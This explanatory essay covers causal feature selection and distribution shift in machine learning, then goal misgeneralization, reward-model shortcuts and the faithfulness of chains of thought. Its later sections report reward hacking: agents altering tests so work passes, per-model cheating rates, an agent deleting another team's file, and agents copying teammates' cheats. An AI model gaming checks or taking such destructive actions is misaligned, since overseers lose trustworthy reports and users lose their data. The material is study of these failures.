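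A strict reviewer might be too quick to reject some features in the dermatology audit, such as brown spots on the surrounding skin. No melanoma guideline mentions these spots, but they may reflect years of sun exposure, which raises the risk of melanoma. Removing this feature would make a classifier worse if it uses the spots for that reason, but safer if it uses them because one clinic's patients were older, and the photographs alone don't show which is true.

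Sound features may also greatly outnumber shortcuts on a developer's list, so even a skilled reviewer may reject more sound features than shortcuts. Suppose a list has 45 sound features and five shortcuts, and the reviewer rejects 10% of the sound features and 60% of the shortcuts. On average, she removes four or five sound features and three shortcuts. Whether the review was still worthwhile depends on how much harm each shortcut would have done. None of the studies described here measured both how often reviewers approve shortcuts and how often the same reviewers reject sound features. To do so, researchers would have to plant known shortcuts among features with good but unfamiliar evidence behind them, and count how many of each the reviewers approve.

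Reviewers could avoid some mistakes of both kinds if they could postpone a verdict. Caruana and colleagues did this with chest pain. They would have removed it from the model or redrawn its graph only if further investigation confirmed their suspicion. Before deciding, a reviewer could ask the developer to check hospital records for whether patients with a history of chest pain were treated sooner or more intensively than others.

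## Whether causal features are the ones that generalize

Even if reviewers judged every causal link correctly, the defence would need the third premise, that causal features generalize and others fail. Theory supports this premise for the direct causes of an outcome, under assumptions that real data often violate. But in an extensive test on real data, models that used only the causes of the outcome did worse in new places than models that used every available feature.

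### Why direct causes stay reliable

*Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) starts from the fact that the distribution of an outcome, given the values of all its direct causes, stays the same when somebody intervenes on any variable except the outcome itself.

Suppose rainfall and fertilizer are the only direct causes of the size of a wheat harvest. A drought makes dry fields more common but doesn't change how much a field yields with a given amount of rain and fertilizer, so a model that learned this relationship stays accurate. A model that predicts the harvest from the price of grain, which is an effect of the harvest, fails once the government fixes the price.

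In the linear case, Y = γ·X_S + ε, where X_S contains the direct causes and ε is noise that is independent of them. If γ and the distribution of ε are the same everywhere, a model that has learned γ has the same squared error everywhere, namely the variance of ε. This depends on three assumptions:

- *The model uses every direct cause.* A model that uses only rainfall will go wrong wherever farmers fertilize more.
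- *The process that produces the outcome does not change.* A new variety of wheat would change it.
- *No hidden variable affects both the outcome and its causes.* If farmers put more fertilizer on poor soil and nobody recorded the soil, the model learns a relationship that holds only where farmers have this habit.

Developers can also use the property in reverse, to look for causes without starting from a causal explanation. Peters and colleagues propose a method that tests every set of variables to see whether its relationship to the outcome is the same in different environments, such as hospitals or years. The method then keeps only the variables common to all the sets that pass. If the environments are too similar, it may keep none.

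Images don't come with a list of variables to test. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, therefore look for stable relationships among the patterns a network learns. If cows stand on grass in 80% of one country's photographs and 90% of another's, the difference is a clue that the link is unstable. Developers usually shuffle the data from all sources together, which destroys this clue. Arjovsky and colleagues keep the environments separate and minimize

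Σ_e [ R_e(Φ) + λ‖∇_{w=1} R_e(w·Φ)‖² ],

where Φ is the network and R_e(Φ) is its error in environment e. To get the second term, multiply the network's output by a number w and measure how fast the error changes as w moves away from 1. The term is zero if no small rescaling would help in that environment. A network that relies on grass ought to rely on it a little more in one country than in the other, so it will usually pay a penalty in at least one of them. The constant λ sets the weight of the penalty.

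They tested the method on handwritten digits coloured red or green. The label says whether the digit is low (0 to 4) or high (5 to 9), but a quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, so a model that reads the digits perfectly is right 75% of the time. Colour matches the label 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other, so ordinary training favours colour. Ignoring colour helps in the test environment because the researchers reversed the correlation there, so that colour matches the label only 10% of the time. If colour had still matched the label 76% of the time, a model using only colour would have been slightly more accurate than one using only the digit.

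The theory in the same paper also emphasizes extremes. A model achieves the lowest possible worst-case error if and only if it uses just the direct causes. But the worst case is taken over every environment that leaves the outcome's own mechanism essentially intact, even one in which somebody sets an effect of the outcome to a million. A developer who expects ordinary differences between hospitals may be giving up a lot of accuracy to protect against events that won't happen. The training method also doesn't always provide that protection. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) describes a simple setting in which the method produces a model that does worse in new environments than one produced by ordinary training.

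### When dropping an effect pays

A small example shows how large a shift has to be before a developer should drop an effect of the outcome. Let X1 be a cause of the outcome Y, and X2 an effect:

Y = X1 + e1
X2 = Y + e2

The noise terms e1 and e2 are independent, with mean zero and variance 1. If a model predicts Y from X1 alone, its error is e1, so the mean squared error is 1. If it predicts Y with the average of X1 and X2, its error is (e1 − e2)/2, so the mean squared error is (1 + 1)/4 = 0.5. Adding the effect, X2, halves the mean squared error because X2 contains information about e1 that the cause, X1, does not.

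Now suppose the variance of e2 becomes v at a new site. The average's error becomes (1 + v)/4, which exceeds 1 only when v is greater than 3. The developer would therefore have done better to leave out the effect only if the variance of its noise more than tripled.

| Change at the new site | Cause alone | Average of both | Both, reweighted for the new site |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
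| Variance of e2 rises to 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Variance of e2 rises to 9 | 1 | 2.5 | 0.9 |
| An unrecorded cause raises Y by 2 for everyone | 5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

In the last row, the model that uses only the cause does much worse than the average because something the developer never measured has changed Y. X2 rises with Y, but X1 does not reflect the change. Dropping effects protects a model against changes in the effects but exposes it to changes in any cause missing from the data.

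The last column applies if the developer knows v, which measures how noisy the effect has become. The best weight on X2 is then 1/(1 + v), and the error is v/(1 + v), which is always below 1. The developer therefore never needs to drop the effect and can instead give it less weight as it gets noisier.

*How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) works through a similar case, loosely based on skin cancer, with two causes and two symptoms. Between two groups of patients, both causes and one symptom shift by t, measured in standard deviations of the noise, while the other symptom keeps its link to the disease. A model that uses only the causes has an error of 1 for any t. A model that uses all four features has an error of 1/3 + t²/9, which is lower than 1 until t reaches about 2.4. Adding only the stable symptom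 to the causes gives an error of 1/2 for any t, so using the causes alone is never the best choice.

The example also shows that a model can fail even when the feature it uses is a genuine cause. If the available data come from two groups that differ only in the first cause, the method from Peters and colleagues identifies that cause and leaves out the second. A model built on the first cause alone has an error of 2 + t², which is higher than the error of a model that uses all four features, however large the shift is.

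### What a robust agent must have learned

Reweighting a symptom correctly requires knowing how the symptom arises. Richens and Everitt (2024) prove a general version of this in *Robust agents learn causal world models*. They count any system that makes decisions in pursuit of a goal as an agent, including a classifier. An agent's *regret* is how much worse its decisions are, on average, than the best possible ones. If an agent has no regret under a large set of distribution shifts, its decisions contain enough information to reconstruct the causal diagram of everything that influences its success, along with the associated probabilities. If its regret is at most a small δ, the reconstruction is approximate, with errors that grow in proportion to δ.

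The proof gives a procedure for extracting the diagram from the agent's decisions. The procedure tests what the agent would do under one intervention, under another, and under random mixtures of the two. At some mixture the agent's decision switches, and that mixture shows how strongly the variables affect one another. Enough of these tests recover all the parameters.

The conditions are demanding, because the agent must cope with interventions on every relevant variable in its environment, including those it can't observe. The theorem covers only tasks in which the decision does not itself change the environment, as in diagnosis, and it excludes some finely balanced cases. It also assumes that the agent knows which shift has occurred, but this makes the result stronger, because any agent that copes without knowing this could also cope if it knew.

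The theorem supports the third premise in one respect, because no training method can make a model robust to all these shifts unless the model picks up causal knowledge. But the theorem concerns what the agent has learned about its environment, and does not imply that every feature it relies on is a cause. In the paper's example of a prediction task, the label causes the features, so even a perfectly robust agent predicts the label from its effects.

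Richens and Everitt describe a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have already received a treatment. To keep making good decisions, the doctor must know how the treatment affects the diseases and how the diseases produce symptoms. The doctor still uses the symptoms but reads them differently. An agent with this kind of knowledge would have kept using extra heartbeats to predict deaths after heart attacks, but would have stopped treating their absence as reassuring in patients on flecainide.

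So the theorem gives little help to a reviewer who checks a list of features one at a time. What makes an agent robust is knowing how to adjust its use of each feature when conditions change, which the list doesn't show. Most classifiers in hospitals today also face far fewer shifts than the theorem requires, and Richens and Everitt expect an agent robust to fewer shifts to need to learn only part of the diagram. A follow-up, *General agents contain world models* (2025), proves a related limit for agents that act over time. An agent that optimizes only its immediate result can do so perfectly without learning how its actions change the world.

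### Sixteen prediction tasks

Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested the premise on 16 tasks that use tables of records, including predicting diabetes, unemployment, voting and death in hospital. Each dataset is divided into domains, so researchers can train a model on some and test it on another. In the diabetes data, for example, the domains are racial groups.

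To classify the features, they consulted published research, government institutions and a medical practitioner.

| Class | Criterion | Examples for diabetes |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | Almost certainly affects the outcome, and the reverse is hard to argue | Sex, education, former smoking, marital status |
| Arguably causal | All causal features, plus those that may also be affected by the outcome or only plausibly affect it | Obesity, diet, exercise, current smoking |
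| Anticausal | The outcome almost certainly affects it, and the reverse is hard to argue | High blood pressure, high cholesterol, heart disease, health insurance |

Of the 25 features in the diabetes data, six were anticausal and 17 were at least arguably causal, including four that were causal. For each selection of features, Nastl and Hardt trained many kinds of model, from decision trees to neural networks, and compared their accuracy inside and outside the training domain. They trained about 42,000 models for the main results.

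In all 16 tasks, the models that used every feature had the best accuracy both inside and outside the training domain, within the margin of error. Models restricted to arguably causal features came second, and those restricted to causal features came third. In seven tasks, the models restricted to causal features did little more than predict the most common answer.

The choice of features hardly mattered for diabetes, where every selection scored about 87% or 88% inside the training domain and about 83% outside it, but it mattered much more for income. For hospital deaths, using every feature gained several percentage points inside the training domain but only two or three outside it, which suggests that part of the advantage did not carry over.

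Models that used only causal features were less accurate, and their accuracy usually didn't fall any less in a new domain. A smaller drop might have made the lower accuracy acceptable to defenders of causal features. In seven tasks, the drop was significantly larger for these models than for those that used every feature. It was clearly smaller only in predicting hospital deaths, because there the causal models predicted the majority outcome. In 15 tasks, the drop for the arguably causal features was indistinguishable from the drop for all features.

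Five tasks included anticausal features. Used alone, these features predicted no better than a constant guess inside the training domain, and in two tasks they did extremely badly outside it. Yet adding them to the causal features improved accuracy outside the domain in all five tasks, which Nastl and Hardt find astounding. The two-variable example suggests that anticausal features may help because an effect can reveal the influence of unrecorded causes.

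The researchers also checked whether they had misclassified some features. They removed causal features one at a time, added others to the arguably causal set, and tried 500 random subsets of features for each task. Almost none of these sets did better than using all the features. The exception was in a task about predicting whether a student would answer a question correctly. Accuracy in new domains improved without the variable for the skill being tested, such as rounding, even though that variable is one of the clearest causes in the study.

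In the eight tasks with enough domains to run them, invariant risk minimization and four related specialized methods did no better than ordinary models trained on the arguably causal features. The method from Peters and colleagues identified any causes in only one of six tasks. Another algorithm classified the number of weeks a person had worked in the past year as a cause of unemployment, though it is more likely a result of it.

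### Objections to the test

The conservative selections almost certainly left out real causes. For hospital deaths, Nastl and Hardt classed only five of 7,491 features as causal. The guarantee for direct causes holds only when all of them are included, so the poor performance of these small sets does not contradict it. Nastl and Hardt agree, and conclude that the theory's assumptions rarely hold in data of this kind. A reviewer would have to work with the same incomplete knowledge, so a rule that accepts only features with near-certain causal status would produce similarly small sets.

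Another objection is that the shifts were mild. In Nastl and Hardt's own simulations, causal features do better only when the shift is strong. They also point out that if the domains differ only in how common each kind of case is, the best classifier for one domain may be best for all of them, and a developer should approximate it as well as possible. The study is therefore limited to ordinary differences between populations and leaves open what would happen after an event like the switch to a new scanner.

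The type of data also matters. Survey designers and hospital staff chose most of these variables because they were informative about people. Such tables seldom contain anything like a watermark, so removing non-causal features mostly removes useful information. The COVID-19 images did contain such marks. Nastl and Hardt mention promising results for causal methods on photographs of wild animals. They also cite two medical tasks where such methods may help, including predicting deaths from pneumonia, the task with the misleading asthma pattern. They argue that defenders of causal methods should find real datasets where the methods succeed.

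The study also tests a stricter rule than the proposed review, which would accept a symptom if its link to the disease holds where people use the model. The result for anticausal features is a good argument for that leniency. But the random subsets are evidence against even this more lenient review. If the tables had contained many harmful features, some of the 500 subsets should have left out enough of them to beat the full set. On data like these, a reviewer who removed features would rarely have improved accuracy in new domains, whatever their reasons.

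Newer work partly favours causal knowledge. *CAFE* (2026) describes a system that uses an approximate causal diagram to build new features from existing ones. The researchers tested it on American census records, which also supplied four of Nastl and Hardt's tasks. The system kept 91% to 95% of its performance when the data shifted from California to Texas or Ohio, or from 2014 to 2018. In two of these three shifts, a rival system that built features from correlations did worse than the original features. In artificial shifts, the strongest rivals lost three to four times as much performance as the causal system, but these shifts were designed to leave the causal mechanisms intact, which favoured the causal system.

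The two studies are compatible, since one compares ways of adding features and the other ways of removing them. Together they suggest that developers should use causal knowledge to decide which features to build, but be more hesitant to use it to discard information they already have.

Kostin and colleagues give two reasons why models restricted to stable features often do worse than ordinarily trained models. Developers usually can't identify the stable features from their data, and even the right set may predict weakly in the setting where the model will be used. A few labelled examples from that setting can help with both problems. The developer trains several candidate models on the original data, each with a different set of features, and uses the new examples to choose or combine them. This requires a minimum number of new examples, which grows with the number of features, plus a number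 roughly proportional to 1/Δ, where Δ is the difference in error between the good candidates and the bad ones.

A large shift creates large differences in performance between candidate models, so a few examples are enough to reveal them. When the differences are small, no method can reliably identify the better model, but choosing the worse one does little harm. Causal knowledge still helps by narrowing the list of candidates. A hospital that can collect a few dozen confirmed diagnoses before it starts using a model may learn more from them than from debating whether each feature is a cause.

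### What makes a correlation spurious

The premise is hard to test partly because people disagree about which features count as bad. In statistics, a spurious correlation is one that is not causal and arises from coincidence or a third variable. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, analysed 65 papers and found that machine-learning researchers often judge correlations by other standards. They identify four:

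- *Relevance.* The correlation should bear on the task.
- *Generalizability.* It should hold in data the model has not seen.
- *Human-likeness.* A person doing the same task would use it.
- *Harmfulness.* Using it should not be socially or ethically harmful.

The metal token in the pneumonia images fails all four tests, which may be why researchers seldom notice that the tests differ. Other features pass some of the tests and fail others.

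The brightness of the night can be a useful proxy for the range of the tides, because the phase of the moon determines both. Brightness doesn't move the sea, so the correlation is spurious in the statistical sense. But it reflects a stable fact of nature, and Bell and Wang note that a model could predict tides from brightness fairly well. The model would fail under a street lamp or thick cloud, so a justification for using brightness would have to specify open country and clear skies.

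The statistical definition makes the opposite error with the watermark. It does not count the watermark as spurious, because the watermark is causally linked to infection, just as lung opacity is.

Which features are relevant depends on how someone has defined the task. Bell and Wang discuss a photograph from a widely used image collection that shows a person holding up a tench, a freshwater fish. The collection has a label for the fish but none for an angler, so researchers would treat the person's hands as irrelevant background. If the task were to describe the photograph, the angler would be as relevant as the fish.

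Requiring features to be human-like would rule out any that specialists do not already use, such as the brown spots in the dermatology audit. This requirement also conflicts with the aim of building systems that outperform people.

A correlation can be real and stable but still harmful to use. Minority groups receive a lot of online abuse, so a comment that mentions one is more likely to be abusive. A filter that relies on this correlation will also remove harmless comments by and about members of those groups. Such a feature could pass a review designed to improve reliability in new settings, so other rules would have to exclude it.

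Generalizability is closest to what people worried about shortcuts care about, but it is incomplete until someone specifies the distributions in which the correlation should hold. No correlation holds under every distribution, because one can always imagine a distribution without it. Bell and Wang found that papers rarely specify these distributions. A developer who has to name the hospitals, machines and years in which a feature should work is being more precise than much of the research.

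### Predictive patterns that people cannot see

Some learned features predict well but have no description that a reviewer could assess. In 2019, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues studied adversarial examples, which are images altered too slightly for people to notice but enough to change a network's answer. They trained a new network on many such images, each labelled with the first network's wrong answer, so a picture that looked like a horse might be labelled "dog". The new network still classified unaltered photographs far better than chance.

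The invisible alterations must therefore have contained patterns that accompany dogs in ordinary photographs. A network that relies on these patterns has not made a statistical mistake, since a test on new photographs from the same source would confirm that they are predictive. But they fail the test of human-likeness, and nobody could write a causal justification for them because nobody can say what they are.

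Whether a developer should remove such patterns depends on who can change them. In the two-variable example, they resemble an effect X2 whose noise an opponent can set at will. That would be a serious weakness in a filter for abusive images, since people have a reason to evade it. In a hospital where nobody tampers with the scans, the danger is that a new scanner or a different way of compressing images might accidentally erase faint patterns. Developers can test for that by compressing the images and running the model again, even though they can't name the patterns. A rule that required an intelligible reason for every feature would exclude these patterns whatever the test showed.

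### Asking for counterfactual robustness

Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, proposes a standard that does not depend on whether a feature is causal. The argument begins with a stopped clock that shows 8:14. Somebody who looks at it at 8:14 forms a true belief about the time, and has good grounds for it because clocks are usually reliable. But the person does not know the time, since the clock would have shown the same thing a minute later. Many philosophers explain this with a *safety condition*, which says that a belief is knowledge only if it could not easily have been wrong.

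A model's output is safe if it is still true in similar situations where the model gives the same output. Suppose a model correctly identifies a gull in front of water. We can check whether this answer is safe by replacing the gull with a warbler and keeping the water. If the model still answers "gull", its first answer was right by luck, even if most birds photographed near water are gulls.

The standard is weaker than a demand that models use only the right features. Vandenburgh gives the example of a model that must report whether x is 0 or 1. It also receives an irrelevant input y, which is 0 or 1 too. The model computes

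z = x + 0.3xy

and answers 1 if z is greater than 0.5. When both inputs are 1, z is 1.3, and an attribution method would reasonably give y some of the credit. But changing y never changes the answer, which is always correct. A reviewer who read the list of important features would object to y, while one who tested the model's answers would find nothing wrong.

Safety also depends on where a model is used. Vandenburgh describes a COVID-19 detector that mistakes SARS, a related disease, for COVID-19. Where SARS is very rare, its positive results may be safe. In a hospital with many SARS patients, every positive result is unsafe, even the correct ones, because the patient could easily have had SARS instead. Likewise, a model needs to withstand adversarial examples only where deliberate tampering is likely, and a hospital might guard against tampering by securing its computers.

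This standard handles the difficult cases better than requiring a causal justification does. Lung opacity passes if the model still gives the right answer when the hospital changes but the patient's condition does not. The watermark fails when someone pastes it onto a healthy patient's image. Invisible patterns pass or fail depending on what happens to the output when ordinary changes in equipment disturb them.

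The difficulty is deciding which situations are similar enough to count. Counting changed pixels doesn't work, because almost every pixel changes if a patient stands a few centimetres to the left, although the situation is practically the same. Vandenburgh leaves a precise measure of similarity to future work. The birds raise a related problem, because gulls really do live near water, and a warbler over the open sea may be too unusual to matter.

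Developers therefore still need causal knowledge, but about the setting rather than about each feature. They need to know that technicians position patients differently, hospitals replace scanners, and admission policies change. Radiographers and hospital managers can tell them much of this without understanding the model, and developers can turn each item into a test. If a model relies on a faint haze that no radiologist recognizes, its developer would have to show that the diagnosis stays correct when the same patients are scanned on a different machine, but would not have to invent an explanation for the haze.

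## Misgeneralization in agents and language models

A reviewer can ask what connects a haze on an X-ray to the disease, because the haze is part of the input. It is less clear what to ask about an *agent*, a system that chooses a series of actions. Developers usually train agents by *reinforcement learning*, which strengthens whatever behaviour earned a reward. An agent may perceive its surroundings correctly and still pursue the wrong goal, and a model trained to grade answers may have learned the wrong standard of quality. A list of input variables would not reveal either error. The developer would have to explain what the agent pursues or the grading model rewards, and why this should lead to what people want in the settings where they will use the system.

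### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to play CoinRun, a simple video game. The character starts at the left of a level, has to avoid enemies and obstacles, and earns points only by reaching a coin. The computer-generated training levels varied widely, but the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

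They call this *goal misgeneralization*, because the agent acts as if it had a different reward from the one used in training. The reward was correct, since it depended only on the coin.

The score alone can make the failure look like partial success. In a later experiment on the same game, described in *CoinRun* (2023), a trained agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels. But a character that runs right will often hit the coin by accident, and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The small difference may only reflect the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

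Suppose the developer had to justify the agent's goal before anyone moved the coin. If the agent pursues the coin, the developer could say that touching the coin produces the reward. If it pursues the right-hand end, the developer could say that running right brings the character to the coin, which produces the reward. Both accounts are true in every training level, and experiments in those levels would confirm both, because a character that doesn't run right never gets the reward. The agent's behaviour there also fits both goals, so a reviewer could accept either account as causally sound without learning which goal the agent has.

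Moving the coin distinguishes these two goals, but other goals may need other tests. Langosco and colleagues made the tall wall at the end permeable to test whether the agent was heading for it. The agent reached the wall in 114 cases, and each time it went through and kept moving right. The training method also uses a second network, the *critic*, which estimates how much reward is still to come. Its estimates were highest just before the wall and did not differ significantly with or without a coin. The two networks had thus learned different proxies for the coin.

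In another of their games, the agent earned points for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, and the test mazes had twice as many keys as chests. In the test mazes, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them. A developer could truthfully have said that keys are a cause of opened chests, and this remained true in the test mazes even though the extra keys were useless.

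More varied training can prevent such failures. Goal generalization in CoinRun improved greatly when 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level learned to find coins everywhere. Other tasks need more variation. When Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese near the corner of a maze, it kept relying on the location until the region containing the cheese was quite large. Developers also have to notice what never varies in training. Somebody who knew that coins might appear elsewhere could have asked for a test on such levels without any theory of what the agent had learned.

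### Shortcuts in reward models

Nobody can write a formula for a good answer, so developers of language models often train a *reward model* to imitate people's choices between pairs of answers. They then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If the reward model gives two answers the scores r₁ and r₂, the predicted probability that people prefer the first is

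σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

A reward model scores answers to predict which ones people will choose. If one answer scores a point higher than another, people should choose it over the other 73% of the time. If people's choices happened to favour long answers, the reward model can learn to add points for length.

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues tested reward models for reliance on length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and agreement with the user. A language model rewrote an answer to add one of these properties, then rewrote the result to remove it. The researchers compared the two rewrites so that both would contain traces of rewriting. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per property.

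On average, the reward models' preferences conflicted with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs, and on more than half for jargon and vagueness. The models tended to favour properties that people slightly disliked, with an average correlation between the properties and preferences of +0.36 for the models and −0.12 for people. Small imbalances in the training data may have contributed. When only one of two training answers contained jargon, people had chosen that answer 54.4% of the time.

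There is a plausible reason to prefer each of the five properties. For example, long answers cover more, lists are easy to read, and technical terms suggest expertise. A reviewer who judged the preferences by these reasons would probably approve several of them. For lists this would be largely right, since people's preference for them is about as strong as the reward models'. The comparison with human judgements showed which preferences were too strong.

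In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) examined five reward models, including the leader on a standard benchmark. An older model favoured long answers. The developers of several newer ones had curated the training data to remove this preference, but these models penalized length, to the point of preferring a short wrong answer to a long correct one. All five also favoured confident wording. When a correct answer began by admitting uncertainty, the models' accuracy fell by 22.6% on average.

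### Training on pairs that differ in one attribute

*Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) distinguishes causal remedies that weaken the influence of spurious attributes from those that strengthen the influence of the attributes that ought to matter. Bharadwaj and colleagues tried a remedy that weakens a spurious attribute such as jargon:

1. They find training pairs in which neither the chosen nor the rejected answer contains much jargon.
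2. A language model rewrites the rejected answer to add jargon while keeping the rest as similar as possible.
3. They add a new pair to the training data, in which the original chosen answer beats the rewritten one.
4. They add some ordinary examples, so that the data does not become too unusual, and train the reward model further.

Suppose the chosen answer scores one point more than the rejected one, and the reward model adds 1.5 points for jargon. Rewriting the rejected answer with jargon puts it half a point ahead, and the model gives the chosen answer only a 38% chance of winning. Training corrects this error by reducing the points added for jargon.

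Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed. But the results varied by property:

| Property | Change in disagreement with people (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 |
| Jargon | −17.1 |
| Length | −3.4 |
| Agreement with the user | +3.8 |
| List formatting | +4.7 |

Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute the two increases to overcorrection, since the models had not favoured lists or agreement more than people did. The design of the pairs probably contributes, because the added property always belongs to the losing answer. The model therefore learns that the property is bad, when it should often learn that it is irrelevant.

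Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, use ties to teach irrelevance. Their method, Crome, starts from the attributes that should determine quality, such as factual accuracy and relevance, which a language model lists. The language model then rewrites answers to make one of these attributes better or worse, and the reward model learns to prefer the better version. Next, the researchers attach pairs of answers to an unrelated question. Both answers are now useless, so any difference in score must come from something like length or style. For these pairs, they minimize

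−½ [log σ(d) + log σ(−d)],

where d is the difference between the two scores. This loss is smallest, at 0.69, when the scores are equal, and rises to 1.13 when they differ by two points.

With one base model, Crome raised accuracy on RewardBench from 81.2% to 87.8%, and on the benchmark's safety questions from 77.5% to 87.1%. It also did better than a rival method on 21 of 23 types of edit that preserve the text's meaning. But its accuracy was still about 20% lower on the edited text than on the original benchmark, compared with about 22% lower for the rival, so much of the sensitivity to wording remained.

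Crome comes close to turning a causal justification into training data. Someone states in advance what should matter, but nobody has to list the shortcuts. The method depends on that statement being right, and a language model that shares a common misconception about good answers would pass it on. The supporting theory also assumes that changing a causal attribute never changes a spurious one, but in practice making an answer clearer often changes its length. The ties are meant to compensate for this, because they include the rewritten pairs.

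### When one bias replaces another

Removing a shortcut from a reward model can make the language model trained on it worse. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model with a penalty for every 100 tokens (words or parts of words) in its answers. The answers became shorter, but the model also expressed more confidence and answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly. Its multiple-choice accuracy stayed the same. Training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused the change.

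A simplified example shows how this can happen. Suppose that length and confidence are normally distributed among a model's usual answers, each with variance 1, and that their correlation is −0.5 because longer answers hedge more. The reward model gives 1 point per unit of length and 0.5 per unit of confidence. Suppose also that the training objective is a common one that limits how far the language model strays from its starting point, with the limit's strength chosen to keep the arithmetic simple. Training then shifts the average of each property by its own weight minus half the other's.

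| Reward | Shift in length | Shift in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Length and confidence | 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 | 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 |
| Confidence only | −0.25 | 0.5 |

The reward model had always rewarded confidence, but its reward for length cancelled the effect. Reviewers would find that the model no longer relied on length and still relied on confidence as much as before, and they would probably approve the correction.

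Lamparth and colleagues prove that this problem arises more generally. Developers usually check a correction on a fixed set of answers, but training moves the language model towards answers that may be rare in that set. No score computed on the fixed set can distinguish a successful correction from one that overcorrects or shifts the bias elsewhere, even if the developers know the true quality of every answer. The team surveyed 30 published corrections and found none reported with the evidence needed to tell these outcomes apart. They recommend testing the answers that result from optimizing against the corrected reward, and tracking several properties besides the targeted one. A reviewer should therefore ask how the trained language model behaves, as well as why each feature in the reward model is justified.

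### Blocking a concept inside the model

Instead of changing the training data, developers can remove a concept from a model's internal activity. Fein and colleagues did this with reward models. To find a direction for uncertainty, they took the average activity for answers that begin with an expression of doubt, subtracted the average for the same answers without it, and scaled the result to length 1. If p is this direction and h is the model's activity for a new answer, they replace h with

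h − (p·h)p,

which leaves no component along p. This reduced the biases about length, uncertainty and the position of an answer without significantly lowering accuracy on a general benchmark. It didn't work well for agreement with the user or for a preference for the style of particular language models. Those biases seem to depend on context in ways that a single direction doesn't capture.

*Concept ablation fine-tuning*, a technique from Casademunt and colleagues (2025), blocks concepts during a language model's fine-tuning. As Fein and colleagues describe it, the technique removes directions taken from sparse autoencoders to steer the model away from misaligned behaviour. If the model can't use a direction during training, it has to fit the training examples in some other way. In principle, the developer doesn't need examples in which the wanted and unwanted concepts occur separately, though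 such examples were essential in CoinRun.

Someone still has to decide which concepts are unwanted, which takes the same judgement as reviewing features but happens earlier. The technique also depends on the autoencoder having found the right directions. The trouble with agreement in reward models suggests that removing one direction at a time may not remove some important concepts. Blocking a concept could also lead the model to learn a correlated one, as the length penalty did.

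### Agents that exploit the scoring

In CoinRun, the reward was correct, but the agent learned the wrong goal. Agents can also exploit a flawed reward, which is called *reward hacking*. For example, a coding agent asked to write a program that passes certain tests can sometimes pass them by changing the tests.

Passing the tests is normally an effect of a correct program, which makes it an anticausal feature like lung opacity. Patients don't alter their X-rays to influence the diagnosis, but an agent can act on the tests directly, and training rewards it whenever that works. The causal link from a correct program to a passed test may have been sound until the agent intervened. A causal justification for a reward therefore has to show that the agent can't produce the sign of success without succeeding at the task, which is a stricter requirement than for a diagnostic feature.

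Current agents differ widely in how often they cheat. *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, published by the security company Gray Swan in December 2026, reports the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, and two of Google's Gemini 4 models cheated in 8.0% and 18.6%. At the high end, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up storage deleted a large file that another team was still using.

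The margins of error are wide, and Claude Opus 5.5's rate of 4.1% could be anywhere from 1.2% to 7.8%. But the gap between the best and worst models is far too large for chance to explain, which suggests that developers can do a lot about the problem. Gray Swan pays for its public evaluations itself, though it also sells private ones to AI developers.

In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the UK's AI Security Institute found no clear relationship between capability and cheating in its cybersecurity tests. Every model it checked tried to cheat at least some of the time, and the rate seemed to depend heavily on how developers had trained the model.

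How often agents cheat also depends on what they see and are told. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. When agents were told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round. Among agents who had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. After seeing an accepted cheat, 70% of agents cheated again on a new problem where they had no teammates' work to copy, compared with 32% of agents who had seen no earlier work. A reviewer who tested one agent working alone could therefore badly underestimate how often it would cheat in a team.

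### A model's own reasons

Developers can ask a language model, unlike an image classifier, why it gave an answer. Many language models also write out a *chain of thought*, a series of reasoning steps, before they answer. Researchers call an explanation *faithful* if it reflects what caused the output. If chains of thought were reliably faithful, developers could learn from them which features the model used and much of the justification for using them, and the difficulty of looking inside the network would matter less.

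A common test of faithfulness adds a hint to a question. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), the model answers a multiple-choice question, then answers it again after being told that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is another option, chosen at random. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably influenced it, and the researchers can check whether its reasoning mentions the professor.

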